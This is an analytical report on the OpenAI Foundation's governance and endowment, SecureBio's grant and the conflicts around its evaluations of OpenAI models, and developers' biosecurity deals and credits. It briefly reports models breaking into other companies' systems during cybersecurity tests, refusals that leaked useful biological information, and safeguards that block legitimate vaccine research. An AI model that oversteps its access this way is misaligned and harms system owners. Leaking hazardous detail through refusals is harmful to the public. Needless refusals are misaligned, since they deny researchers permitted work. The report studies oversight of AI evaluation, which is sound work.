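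In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation told job applicants that it was a nonprofit separate from the company and that it "operates independently". Three weeks later it again called itself separate, but added that it controls the company and owns a significant stake in it. Both descriptions can be legally accurate, but in practice an organisation can't supervise a company closely and also keep its distance from it.

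The two boards overlap heavily. In January 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial firm BNY joined both boards in July. In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became a foundation director and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

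Christiano is a serious choice to challenge the company on safety, but he is not a complete outsider. He led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021. He is also a senior adviser at CAISI, which has tested OpenAI's models. He will stay out of all model evaluations and OpenAI matters there. Directors who sit on both boards still greatly outnumber those who don't.

His appointment came shortly before a deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, who are not on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano meet that condition. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) differs slightly, in that it requires at least one "current" foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board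 within a year. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the shared directors would have had to leave the company's board. California may well read the word more loosely.

Several senior staff also came from the company. Besides Zaremba, they include Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president who leads the work with civil society, and Jeff Arnold, an early OpenAI employee who became director of operations. People who have built these models probably understand the dangers better than most grantmakers, but they may also share the company's assumptions or still own stock in it. The foundation could publish a rule on the financial interests of staff who decide on grants to OpenAI's assessors, similar to Apollo Research's rule for its own employees.

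Some of the foundation's staff come from outside OpenAI. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the life sciences programme, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. The foundation was still hiring for more than 20 roles in August, including a head of grant operations, so its staff could look quite different in a year.

Under the California agreement, the company must also provide the foundation with staff, AI models and other resources without charge when the foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This formally protects the foundation, but most of its board members also sit on the company's board. OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* lists a job that involves managing the partnership with the company for model access and computing power.

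### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring, because their offices oversee charities. They agreed not to object in return for a list of conditions, most of which concern the foundation's power over the company:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and must ignore what shareholders stand to gain.
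- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits.
- The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

The foundation's directors also have a legal duty to its mission and to the public. Those who serve on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer gives this training with outside lawyers, which is slightly odd because the training is meant to teach directors not to favour the company.

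These powers are substantial, but the California agreement contains very little about how the foundation makes grants, which would matter more to a biosecurity nonprofit. It requires the foundation to pursue its charitable purpose and provides for conflict-of-interest policies across OpenAI. It does not set a minimum for annual giving, require the foundation to diversify its endowment, or specifically bar the company's executives from having a say in grants.

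General charity law doesn't require the OpenAI Foundation to spend a minimum amount either. Most large American foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply. Five percent of its assets at the end of 2025 would be more than $8 billion, about eight times what it has approved since the spring. A foundation that started 2025 with almost no money could not sensibly have spent that much at once. But without a minimum, the directors can slow its spending whenever they like, and grantees have no legal basis for expecting them not to.

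### What a fall in OpenAI's value would do

OpenAI's nonprofit had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in company shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times on a new tax filing. That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

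The value of those shares has probably risen since, but nobody knows by how much. Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026) reported that in September 2026 investors offered to buy in at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. The latest figure is from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), which reported that on 1 December OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered its September target of at least $1.4 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected. OpenAI had not completed the deal, so the $1.25 trillion is an asking price.

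We assume here that the foundation still owns 26% of the company, the figure OpenAI gave in October 2025, and we exclude its rights to further shares. The true percentage may now be lower, because selling new shares to investors dilutes existing owners.

| Value of OpenAI | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion (September target) | $364 billion |
| $1.25 trillion (December target) | $325 billion |
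| $625 billion (half the December target) | $162.5 billion |
| $96 billion (92% below the December target) | $25 billion |

On these assumptions, the change in OpenAI's target between September and December reduced the endowment by $39 billion, more than the $25 billion pledge. But the foundation could lose half of what remained and still have, on paper, more than six times what it has promised.

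A shortage of cash is the more likely problem. The foundation can't pay a laboratory in unlisted shares, so it must sell some, borrow or find money elsewhere, and buyers tend to be scarce when a price is falling. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, so the foundation has no public market to sell in until then. In a bad year the directors would probably honour signed grants and put off new ones. A nonprofit in the last year of its grant would then be in trouble, even if the foundation were still worth $100 billion.

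Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the foundation to diversify its assets for this reason. The foundation could probably sell part of its financial stake and keep its right to appoint the company's directors, because that right comes from a special class of stock.

Diversifying would also reduce a conflict of interest. At the December target, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation more than $3 billion, about three times what it has approved in grants since the spring. The company's directors must ignore such losses when they decide whether a model is safe to release, but no comparable rule covers a grant officer deciding whether to fund a study that could embarrass the company.

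### The critics and the foundation's answer

Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". Companies use such programmes to do good in ways that also suit the business. Bracy objects to who controls the money, and said her description would be true whether the foundation spent $50 million or $50 billion.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation makes the same point by citing a precedent. In the 1990s, California let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only after they permanently set aside their charitable assets. Those assets funded new foundations with their own boards, such as the California Endowment, whereas OpenAI's charitable assets stayed with a board that also runs the business.

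Others doubt that the foundation controls the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted one critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. That goes a little too far, since the nonprofit's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in late 2023. But he soon returned, so the episode is weak evidence that the board could overrule the company for long.

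Taylor answers that the connection is deliberate. His 2025 *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* describes a nonprofit that would both control the company and share directly in its success, so the money available for charity would grow with the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark is a respectable precedent. It controls a drug company and uses the profits to fund research on a huge scale. Critics reply that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants, and that the OpenAI Foundation does not yet have either.

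Taylor is right that the arrangement can produce a lot of money. Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation called the first grants "embarrassingly small", but the OpenAI Foundation has since approved $1 billion, which largely addresses his criticism. Taylor's argument is about the endowment's size, though, and doesn't resolve Bracy and Bell's question of who decides how to spend it. A larger endowment could make their worry more serious, because more nonprofits would come to depend on it.

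The foundation has funded at least one of its critics. PICO California, a community organising network in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 to spend as it liked. The grant put no limits on its advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and PICO said it would go on pressing the foundation. But during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the internal communications of several nonprofits, including members of the same coalition, to look for links to Musk. The company had a legal reason to ask, but some recipients saw the subpoenas as intimidation.

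PICO's grant is encouraging but only weak evidence that the foundation is independent of OpenAI, because a community network has little power over the company's products. The foundation would give stronger evidence if it funded research that gave OpenAI a reason to delay a model, and then renewed the grant.

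## Can one nonprofit take the foundation's money and test the company's models?

SecureBio is already doing both. The OpenAI Foundation has granted SecureBio's Detection division $17.2 million, while SecureBio's AI division tests OpenAI's models. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging, since SecureBio published a critical assessment of GPT-5.5 while waiting for the foundation's decision and still got the grant. But SecureBio's protections work much better against open pressure than against the influence of hoping for a second grant, which Detection will probably want in 2027.

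### What the money buys

Detection involves sequencing genetic material from sewage and nasal swabs to look for outbreaks. Someone has to collect each sample, get it to a laboratory and prepare its genetic material so that a machine can read huge numbers of short fragments. Software then flags suspicious fragments, including ones that suggest somebody engineered a virus. A separate AI tool adds background information to the flags and picks out those most worth an expert's time.

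At the time of the grant, all this took fourteen days. SecureBio plans to cut that to three within a year, mostly through better transport, automated preparation and faster data processing rather than new science. If infections doubled every four days, an outbreak would grow nearly sevenfold in the eleven days saved.

SecureBio also plans to sequence more material, which should help it notice a pathogen while it is still rare. Its laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week, but has run well below that because the consumables are expensive. SecureBio is aiming for 80 billion read pairs a week (a read pair is one fragment read from both ends). The grant will also extend the nasal swab programme to three more cities and pay for tests of whether the system misses whole classes of virus. Staff and outside consultants will look for gaps that an attacker could exploit.

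This is a lot of money for SecureBio. The whole organisation took in $7.3 million and spent $4.3 million in 2024, according to Lucidodata, a website that analyses nonprofits' tax filings. The new grant, meant for about a year of work in one division, is four times that spending. It is also five times the February 2025 grant for the same detection project listed in Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory*. SecureBio has grown since 2024, so these comparisons overstate the grant's share of its current budget, but that share must still be large.

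### How the grant came about

The discussions started in May 2025, when Jeff Kaufman, who leads Detection, met Yo Shavit, who worked on national security policy at OpenAI. Shavit was thinking about how to prepare for models that could seriously help someone start a pandemic. When Kaufman shared his notes from a call with Shavit, his team's main response was that OpenAI might start by not making such models. Kaufman thought this was partly fair, but he believed the world would need better defences even if OpenAI stopped, because other companies were also advancing quickly.

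Over the following months, Shavit introduced Kaufman to Zaremba, and Shavit and Zaremba then left the company for the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation announced Zaremba's move in the same update that made better detection of biological threats one of its aims. Kaufman kept talking to both men in their new jobs.

When the AI team assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Detection had been working on the grant application for months. It had received very positive signals but no answer, which Kaufman considers the most sensitive stage. The AI team's leaders knew about the application and published their criticisms anyway. SecureBio announced the award later that year.

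This history makes the foundation look less separate from the company than its legal status suggests, because the relationship moved with the people from one to the other. But Kaufman says Shavit was very clear that the foundation did not want to influence the AI team's work. Shavit also asked to review SecureBio's policies to check that they were strong enough, which a funder hoping for favours would have little reason to do.

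### The protections

SecureBio keeps the money in a separate account and charges only Detection's expenses to it. Kaufman wanted this arrangement, and the foundation made it a condition of the grant. The two divisions also have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables, and nobody in Detection reviews the AI team's assessments before publication. Kaufman has told Jasper Götting, who became head of the AI division in mid-2026, that the AI team should not consider whether a report might cost Detection its funding.

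The grant places no limits on what any part of SecureBio may research, publish or say. In the grant announcement, SecureBio listed OpenAI among three developers whose models had recently broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Kaufman, whose division had just received $17.2 million from OpenAI's foundation, later agreed with a reader that OpenAI had been reckless.

But those terms cover only the grant. The AI team tests unreleased models under separate arrangements with the company, and any confidentiality clauses in those arrangements would still apply.

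The foundation's grant may also help the AI team indirectly, despite the restriction on spending. SecureBio can use the $4 million it received from Open Philanthropy for anything, and the foundation's grant may free some of that money for the AI team by covering Detection's costs. This wouldn't break any rule, and most restricted grants have the same effect. But losing the foundation's support could then leave both divisions with less money.

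### Where the two divisions meet

Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, is in charge of both divisions and closely involved in the AI team's work. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, his farewell post as head of the AI division, Donoughe described Götting as a close partner to him and Mueller on every technical and strategic decision of the past two years. Mueller also has to worry about whether Detection can pay its staff, but the rule that keeps Detection employees away from draft assessments doesn't cover him.

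The board is in a similar position because it is responsible for the whole organisation, and part of a director's job is to consider the possible loss of a grant this large. SecureBio's *Director of Operations*, a job advertisement from around the start of 2025, lists operations as another division reporting to Mueller, so some support staff presumably serve both sides too.

The separation doesn't extend to Mueller and the board, who have the strongest reason to care about both the assessments and the grant. None of this suggests that they would ask for a gentler report. Still, SecureBio could reduce the problem by saying publicly that they don't see assessments of OpenAI's models before publication. That would be awkward for an executive director who helps run the AI team, but it would take little effort.

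The divisions' staff also work together. The AI team helped to build the tool that sorts Detection's flagged sequences, and Mueller and Donoughe wrote that they wanted more such projects. This is a sensible use of the two teams' skills, but if AI staff now improve that tool, either the foundation's money pays for some of their time or the AI division works on Detection's project for free. As a simple precaution, the nonprofit could keep anyone who does such work off assessments of OpenAI's models.

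Detection also benefits when the AI team reports alarming results. One of SecureBio's arguments for faster warning is that leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested. This incentive does not necessarily offset any wish to please OpenAI, because the two affect different parts of a report. An assessor could serve both by stressing a model's abilities while going easy on its safeguards.

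### The second grant

One reader told Kaufman that a real gesture of independence would have been a multi-year grant, so that SecureBio would not stay tied to OpenAI. Kaufman replied that he had asked for only one year, and that this might have been a strategic mistake.

By the second half of 2027, SecureBio's Detection team should be sampling in more cities and sequencing much more material, and it will have to keep buying consumables to continue. SecureBio says that a system large enough to protect a country would need significantly more money. Coefficient Giving has moved metagenomic early warning outside its core interests, so the OpenAI Foundation is an obvious funder to ask again.

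This makes the evidence from April less reassuring. A rejection then would have lost Detection an expansion it had not yet started. Kaufman estimates that refusing all money linked to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. In 2027 a rejection could force SecureBio to shrink an existing programme and perhaps lay off staff. Everyone in the AI division will know this even if nobody at the foundation mentions it.

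There may be other donors by then. One purpose of the grant is to show governments and philanthropists what a larger system would cost and what it could do, and a government contract would make SecureBio much less dependent on the foundation. But Kaufman thinks it would have been extremely hard to raise enough if SecureBio had also refused money from Anthropic employees and other donors with links to AI companies, a group in which he would probably include Coefficient Giving. Detection would probably have had to shrink a great deal or do work it considered less valuable.

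### What Kaufman and his critics say

Kaufman doesn't claim that the protections remove the conflict. His main fear is that SecureBio's evaluations could subtly become more generous without anyone explicitly asking for that. He has the same concern about donations from Anthropic employees, since SecureBio tests Anthropic's models too. He has asked the public to speak up if SecureBio is ever unfairly positive about either company, or unfairly negative because it is trying too hard to prove its independence.

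He also points out that SecureBio already had a closer tie to OpenAI. The company covered the AI team's costs for the GPT-5.5 assessment, so its money went to the team that wrote the report, not to a separate division. In an essay published with Donoughe's farewell, Mueller says the AI programme grew out of demand from developers. So even if SecureBio had refused the grant, its AI division would still have had a financial relationship with OpenAI.

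Kaufman is right that the fee is more direct, but the grant is far bigger, at about twelve times the annual cost of SecureBio's entire AI programme in early 2024. An assessor could be willing to risk losing one fee but hesitate to endanger colleagues' jobs. The grant also comes on top of the fees, so saying that the fees are worse is a weak argument for accepting it.

Kaufman's biggest worry about assessments in general is that companies decide who gets access and on what terms. He thinks the best remedy, though not a great one, is for governments to require testing. There is no sign that the grant discussions got SecureBio special access. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, also received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals, and OpenAI let it read the model's raw reasoning.

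Kaufman has promised that if anyone uses Detection's funding to pressure the AI team, he will say so publicly and use whatever leverage he has, up to resigning. The promise is serious because a resignation for that reason would embarrass both SecureBio and the foundation. But he can act only on pressure he knows about, and the rule that keeps him out of the AI team's reviews would make it hard for him to notice its drafts becoming more lenient. The reader who wanted a longer grant objected instead that SecureBio would replace him with someone with fewer qualms.

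The same reader asked whether the AI team had felt free to object or had only given rote answers. Kaufman said he had talked with the team a lot, and its members had repeatedly encouraged him to accept because they didn't expect the money to affect their work. They know that work better than anyone, but it is hard to tell a colleague to turn down $17.2 million, and people are not very good at predicting gradual changes in their own judgement.

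The reader also wanted SecureBio to begin every report with a warning that companies should slow or stop AI development. Kaufman personally agrees that they should, but he refused because he thought the warning would distract from the technical work and lead people to dismiss it. His refusal seems reasonable, since an assessor can be independent without campaigning. The reader's worry that the grant gives OpenAI political cover is harder to answer, and Kaufman calls it his largest concern.

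Other assessors have different rules. Apollo Research refuses other grants from organisations whose models it evaluates. The foundation is legally separate from the company, so the wording of Apollo's rule might permit a grant like SecureBio's, but accepting one would defeat much of the rule's purpose. Kaufman thinks any future government rules on assessors' conflicts of interest would allow SecureBio's grant, with suitable disclosures and firewalls. He may be right, but outsiders can easily check a ban, whereas they have to take most of a firewall on trust.

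Kaufman, who heads the division that was seeking the grant, considers the GPT-5.5 report the strongest evidence that SecureBio's firewall works. He calls the model's safeguards "illusory" on the tests where its refusals gave away useful information. The SecureBio team that found this problem left it out of its own summary. The omission makes the report weaker evidence than Kaufman suggests, though it doesn't show that the team held back.

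### Signs that the firewall was failing

The clearest sign of influence would be a change in how SecureBio describes OpenAI's models but not other companies' models. Its two assessments from before the award provide a baseline. In the second, SecureBio thanked OpenAI's team but also put GPT-5.6 Sol's weak refusal score in the public summary. Several gentler reports on OpenAI models with poor refusal scores would be much stronger evidence than a single gentler report, which might only mean that the model was safer.

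Where a report puts bad news matters too. If SecureBio's summary mentioned that a rival's refusals leaked information, but the same finding about OpenAI appeared only in the detailed results, most readers would be misled even if every score were accurate. The effect would be similar if SecureBio stopped publishing its own reports on OpenAI's models but kept publishing them on other developers' models.

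Disclosure is easier to check. SecureBio has promised to disclose conflicts of interest relevant to each assessment, and a $17.2 million grant from the foundation is plainly relevant to any report on an OpenAI model. A report that failed to mention it would be an early warning. METR put its note about OpenAI's right of approval at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report, and SecureBio could mention the grant just as prominently. It should also disclose pending grant applications, since Kaufman thinks the wait for a decision is the most sensitive time.

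The rules could change. SecureBio says it will keep a time-stamped log of changes to its assessment practices, so outsiders could see whether it loosened them shortly before asking for more money. It would also be worrying if Detection staff began reviewing assessments, or if the AI team began relying on the foundation's money for salaries.

Departures are harder to interpret. Donoughe left the AI division in the same year as the award, but he said the decision was his own, went to RAND to work on emergency preparedness, and stayed on as an adviser. An unexplained resignation by Kaufman or Götting would be more troubling, particularly just after a disputed report.

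If SecureBio publishes a harsh report on an OpenAI model in early 2027 and the foundation then renews the grant on the same terms, that would be better evidence than anything available now. A refusal to renew would be ambiguous, because the foundation might have changed its priorities or decided that Detection had missed its three-day target. The foundation could reduce that doubt by publishing the results it expects from Detection well before the decision.

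## What do developers gain from investing in biosecurity startups and giving away model access?

Developers also support biosecurity by buying shares in startups and by giving away access to their models. Either can cost them much less than the announced sum. Either can also benefit them, such as through a profit, a new customer or a better idea of what their models can do in biology. Recipients can gain a lot too, especially from a model that the public can't buy.

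OpenAI had a part in all five of these deals, but its cash contribution is public for only one of them:

| Deal | Announced total | What developers gave |
|---|---|---|
| Valthos, October 2025 | $30 million | Part of the total, amount not public |
| Red Queen Bio, November 2025 | $15 million | Part of the total, amount not public |
| Rosalind Biodefense, May 2026 | None | Free use of a biology model |
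| 14 policy grants, August 2026 | Up to $2 million | $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab, October 2026 | Up to £300 million | Up to £200 million in credits, access and technical help, but no cash |

### What the two startups make

Valthos, a New York company, makes software that combines biological data from governments and businesses, including data from air and wastewater monitoring. It uses AI to spot emerging threats and judge how dangerous they are. Valthos is also developing AI that would update the design of a drug or vaccine as a pathogen changes, and plans to leave manufacturing to partners such as pharmaceutical companies. It had nine people when it announced its plans, according to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI backs a new venture trying to thwart AI bio attacks*, a repost of a Bloomberg report.

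The $30 million came from OpenAI and two venture capital firms, Founders Fund and Lux Capital. There is no particular reason to expect that they split it equally, which would make OpenAI's share $10 million. PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats* names the investor as the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, so it isn't clear how much of the money was OpenAI's own.

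Red Queen Bio works on medical defences. It grew out of HelixNano, the vaccine startup that had been awarded $10 million by the FTX Future Fund. Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* that OpenAI led Red Queen Bio's $15 million seed round (a startup's first sizeable investment) and that three other firms also invested. A lead investor usually contributes the most, but not always more than half.

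By September 2026, Red Queen Bio was using AI to design antibodies against bird flu and future viruses and had raised $36 million in total, according to *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026). That is $21 million more than the seed round, but the total doesn't show whether OpenAI invested again.

Some people at OpenAI had a personal financial interest in the Red Queen Bio deal. Chief executive Sam Altman and board member Nicole Seligman had invested in HelixNano, so both were due to receive shares in Red Queen Bio. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had an indirect stake that OpenAI valued at less than $2,500. OpenAI told Seetharaman that the executives took no part in approving the investment, which it left to its chief compliance officer and to directors without a conflict.

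That is the usual way to handle such a conflict, and the sums may be small. But OpenAI's valuation covered only Kwon's stake, which was probably the least important of the three. The directors' approval is the stronger protection, because the compliance officer works for a company that Altman runs.

### How a stake differs from a grant

The terms of both investments are private. In a typical early round, investors get preferred shares. If someone buys the company for a low price, these shares entitle investors to recover their money before the founders receive anything. Investors often also get regular financial reports and the right to buy more shares later. A lead investor may get a seat on the board.

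A grant ends when the recipient has spent it, whereas an investor keeps its stake until it sells or the company fails. This makes a startup more secure in one way than a nonprofit like SecureBio, because it doesn't have to ask for a renewal after a year. But most startups eventually need to raise more money, and new investors tend to ask why an existing one has stopped contributing. A startup that falls out with its investor also can't end the relationship by turning down more money, since the investor will still own part of it.

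A startup such as Valthos also needs customers, whereas SecureBio can spend its OpenAI Foundation grant on monitoring that never earns revenue. Valthos expects the US government to be one of its main customers, which is risky while the government is cutting biodefence. Daniel Regan of the Council on Strategic Risks warned, in the report reposted by Infinity Compliance, that privately funded biodefence companies struggle to get out of the "valley of death", the period when a company is spending its investors' money but hasn't yet found enough buyers.

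Profit is unlikely to be OpenAI's main reason for investing. Even if it had supplied all $45 million of the two rounds and the shares had risen tenfold, its stake would be worth $450 million, less than 0.04% of the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December 2026.

Kwon told Seetharaman that OpenAI wanted to make the whole "ecosystem" more resilient, and that more technology is one of the best ways to reduce the risk. He has a point, but investing in defences doesn't require OpenAI to change its own models, and neither do the foundation's grants for them. OpenAI might also hope to improve its reputation or gain influence over policy.

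OpenAI probably also learns from the startups' findings, which could improve its safeguards. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio on the deal, describes the startup as a partner of leading AI developers in identifying threats. HelixNano had already worked with OpenAI on tests of biological risk.

But a startup that looks for dangers in AI models has a conflict of interest if a developer owns part of it. If Red Queen Bio discovered that an OpenAI model made some kind of attack much easier, publishing the finding could hurt OpenAI, its lead investor, which might have a say in its next round of funding. SecureBio's fees and grant create a similar conflict, but it could drop OpenAI as a client and decline further grants.

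Some critics raised a different concern when Red Queen Bio launched. They asked how it would keep its research on threats from creating new ones, and complained that its founders hadn't answered. The concern applies to anyone who studies possible attacks in order to prepare for them, whoever the investors are. More openness about security would help, though the company could hardly publish everything.

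Developers' biggest deals in biology have little to do with biosecurity. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* cites reports that Anthropic paid $400 million for Coefficient Bio, a drug discovery startup (not to be confused with the grantmaker Coefficient Giving). That is almost nine times what all investors together put into the Valthos and Red Queen Bio seed deals.

### What no investor will fund

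Much biosecurity work is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay. If sewage monitoring catches an outbreak early, everyone in the city is safer. Valthos may be able to sell software that interprets the results, but a government or foundation will usually have to pay for collecting and sequencing the samples.

Some of the work has no customer, such as NTI's efforts to strengthen the international norm against biological weapons, or a campaign for a law that makes DNA manufacturers screen their orders. Laboratory trials like Active Site's are hard to sell because they are most useful when anyone can read the results for free.

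In other cases a product exists but the market is unreliable. An investor might back a company that makes respirators but would be less keen to pay for a warehouse full of them in case of a pandemic. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that the measures needed to reduce the risk already exist, but that the field lacks teams to work out priorities and build the infrastructure. They also point out that physical defences don't improve at the pace of computing.

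Red Queen Bio has a similar problem, because no patient needs an antibody against a virus that doesn't exist yet. Its founders want governments to create market incentives for such defences, and have looked to catastrophe insurance for ideas. Without such incentives, the most likely American buyer is an agency such as BARDA, whose budget the administration wants to cut.

### The grant to NTI

OpenAI is paying for NTI's project with cash and *credits*, which are prepaid allowances for using a company's models, so the project doesn't need an investor. In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 projects on how society should adapt to AI from more than 400 applications. Most concern subjects like jobs, taxes and public services, and only NTI's is plainly about biosecurity.

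NTI will examine whether the law allows experts in different countries to securely share information about what AI models can do in biology, the risks and the possible remedies. It will then design a basic system for sharing it. Hayley Severance of NTI told Scientific American (*OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*) that rules differ between jurisdictions, and that people need to know before they meet what they may discuss. NTI will use the credits to label information so that it can analyse more of it.

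Accounts differ on how much OpenAI offered in credits. Scientific American reported that each recipient could get up to $1 million in credits, which would make the credits worth as much as 14 times the cash. But OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits as totals for all the projects, and *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports the same. The confusion may have started with OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which in April offered grants "of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in API credits", since a reader could easily take both limits to apply to each grant.

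An equal split would give each project about $71,000 in cash and at most $71,000 in credits. OpenAI has not said how much NTI will get. The projects last six months, so $71,000 might cover one employee and some expenses. The average grant in the AI Safety Fund's open round was more than six times as large.

OpenAI also influenced the choice of subject. Its *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required applicants to pick at least one of the company's policy proposals and to develop, evaluate or challenge it.

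### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI built the model GPT-Rosalind for life science research and offers it to vetted users. Through the Rosalind Biodefense programme, OpenAI lets approved organisations use the model for free to build defences. It has also given access to some American and allied public bodies.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes what the first users planned to do:

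- Fourth Eon Biosecurity screens DNA orders by what a sequence would do, which could catch a new design that resembles nothing on a list of known pathogens. It wanted to test the model for writing threat assessments.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was looking at whether the model could help scientists choose better candidates for drugs and other countermeasures.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to add the model to a system for engineering proteins.
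- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, got access to support its goal of producing vaccines against new threats within 100 days.

These are serious organisations with sensible plans, but OpenAI was announcing the start of the work and had no results to report. It also didn't say how much the free access was worth.

OpenAI asks for something in return. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results, which is good for the public. The company is also particularly interested in projects that reveal new uses for AI in the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, partners will help produce evidence that informs its safeguards and evaluations.

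Skilled biologists will, in effect, test OpenAI's product on real problems, and some may become paying customers. A company would normally pay consultants a lot for that kind of feedback. The exchange is still fair if the biologists get useful work done, and what they learn about the model's weaknesses could make it safer.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced a much larger arrangement on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent nonprofit that will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing power and model credits, along with access through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic has promised "up to" £100 million in credits, access and technical support, so it could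 contribute less.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash. The lab can't use it for salaries, rent or laboratory supplies, so the £100 million of public money will have to pay for those unless other donors join, as the government hopes philanthropists will.

If the lab employed 100 scientists for five years, it would have £200,000 per scientist per year for everything except AI, and up to £400,000 for AI. These numbers are only an illustration, because the announcement gave no start date and didn't say what period the money would cover. Some biological modelling needs a huge amount of computing power, so the lab may find a use for its whole AI allocation. But a director with £300 million in cash would probably spend less of it on AI and more on laboratories.

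### What a credit is worth

None of the companies explains in these announcements how it values its credits, but they presumably use list prices, the prices ordinary customers pay. A list price has to help cover the cost of training the model and the company's other expenses, plus any profit. Once the model is finished, letting one more organisation use it mostly costs the company electricity and computer time, and the extra cost is low if the computers would otherwise be idle.

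If a developer's computers are fully booked, giving away credits means turning away paying customers, so the credits cost the developer close to their list price. Outsiders can't work out the true cost without knowing how busy the computers are.

List prices also overstate what the recipient gains, because few nonprofits would have bought that much AI with their own money. Suppose a nonprofit that had planned to spend $10,000 on a company's models receives $71,000 in credits from that company. The credits save it $10,000. It uses another $20,000 of credits on extra analysis, which is helpful but not worth the full price, and lets the rest expire.

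The developer can announce a gift of $71,000, but the nonprofit has gained between $10,000 and $30,000. If running the model costs 40% of the list price, the developer has spent $12,000. A $71,000 cash grant would have cost the developer the full amount, and the nonprofit could have used it to hire someone.

Credits often expire. According to a listing by Granted AI, a smaller OpenAI programme offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which they must use within 12 months, with no extensions. Those credits work only on OpenAI's models. NTI and the UK lab may have better terms, but any comparison of gifts should consider how much the recipient used.

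Credits that work only on one company's models can keep a startup using those models after the credits run out. Suppose a startup builds a DNA screening system around GPT-Rosalind. It will adapt its software to that model and test thoroughly which dangerous orders the system catches. Switching to another company's model would mean repeating much of that testing, so the startup may prefer to pay OpenAI's prices even if a rival is cheaper. Its system could also stop working properly if OpenAI withdrew the model or changed how it responds to questions about pathogens.

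NTI faces less risk because it could label documents with almost any good model. The UK lab also faces less risk than a small startup, since it will have models from at least two competing developers and possibly from Google DeepMind. It could reduce the risk further by testing its most important tools on more than one company's model from the start.

### Why defenders may still want access

Biodefence laboratories need more than money from AI developers. Public models refuse many requests about dangerous pathogens, and their filters can't always distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker. Experts told NTI that safeguards often get in the way of legitimate work. Even a well-funded laboratory may therefore be unable to get help with the viruses it is trying to defend against.

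For that laboratory, access to a less restricted model could be worth far more than the list price, because the model has no good substitute. The credits in NTI's grant and the access given to Livermore shouldn't be valued in the same way, because NTI could buy what it needs on the open market and Livermore might not be able to.

OpenAI argues that defenders should have an advantage over attackers, and the misuse cases that Anthropic disrupted give this argument some support. If attackers get around access controls while legitimate scientists obey them, the scientists could end up with worse tools than the people they are trying to stop.

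The developer created this scarcity, though, and decides which defenders get access. A scientist who had criticised OpenAI might wonder whether the criticism had counted against their application, and OpenAI says it can't give detailed feedback on rejections. The system would be fairer if developers published their criteria and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company. A public body could also vet applicants, if developers agreed to accept its decisions.

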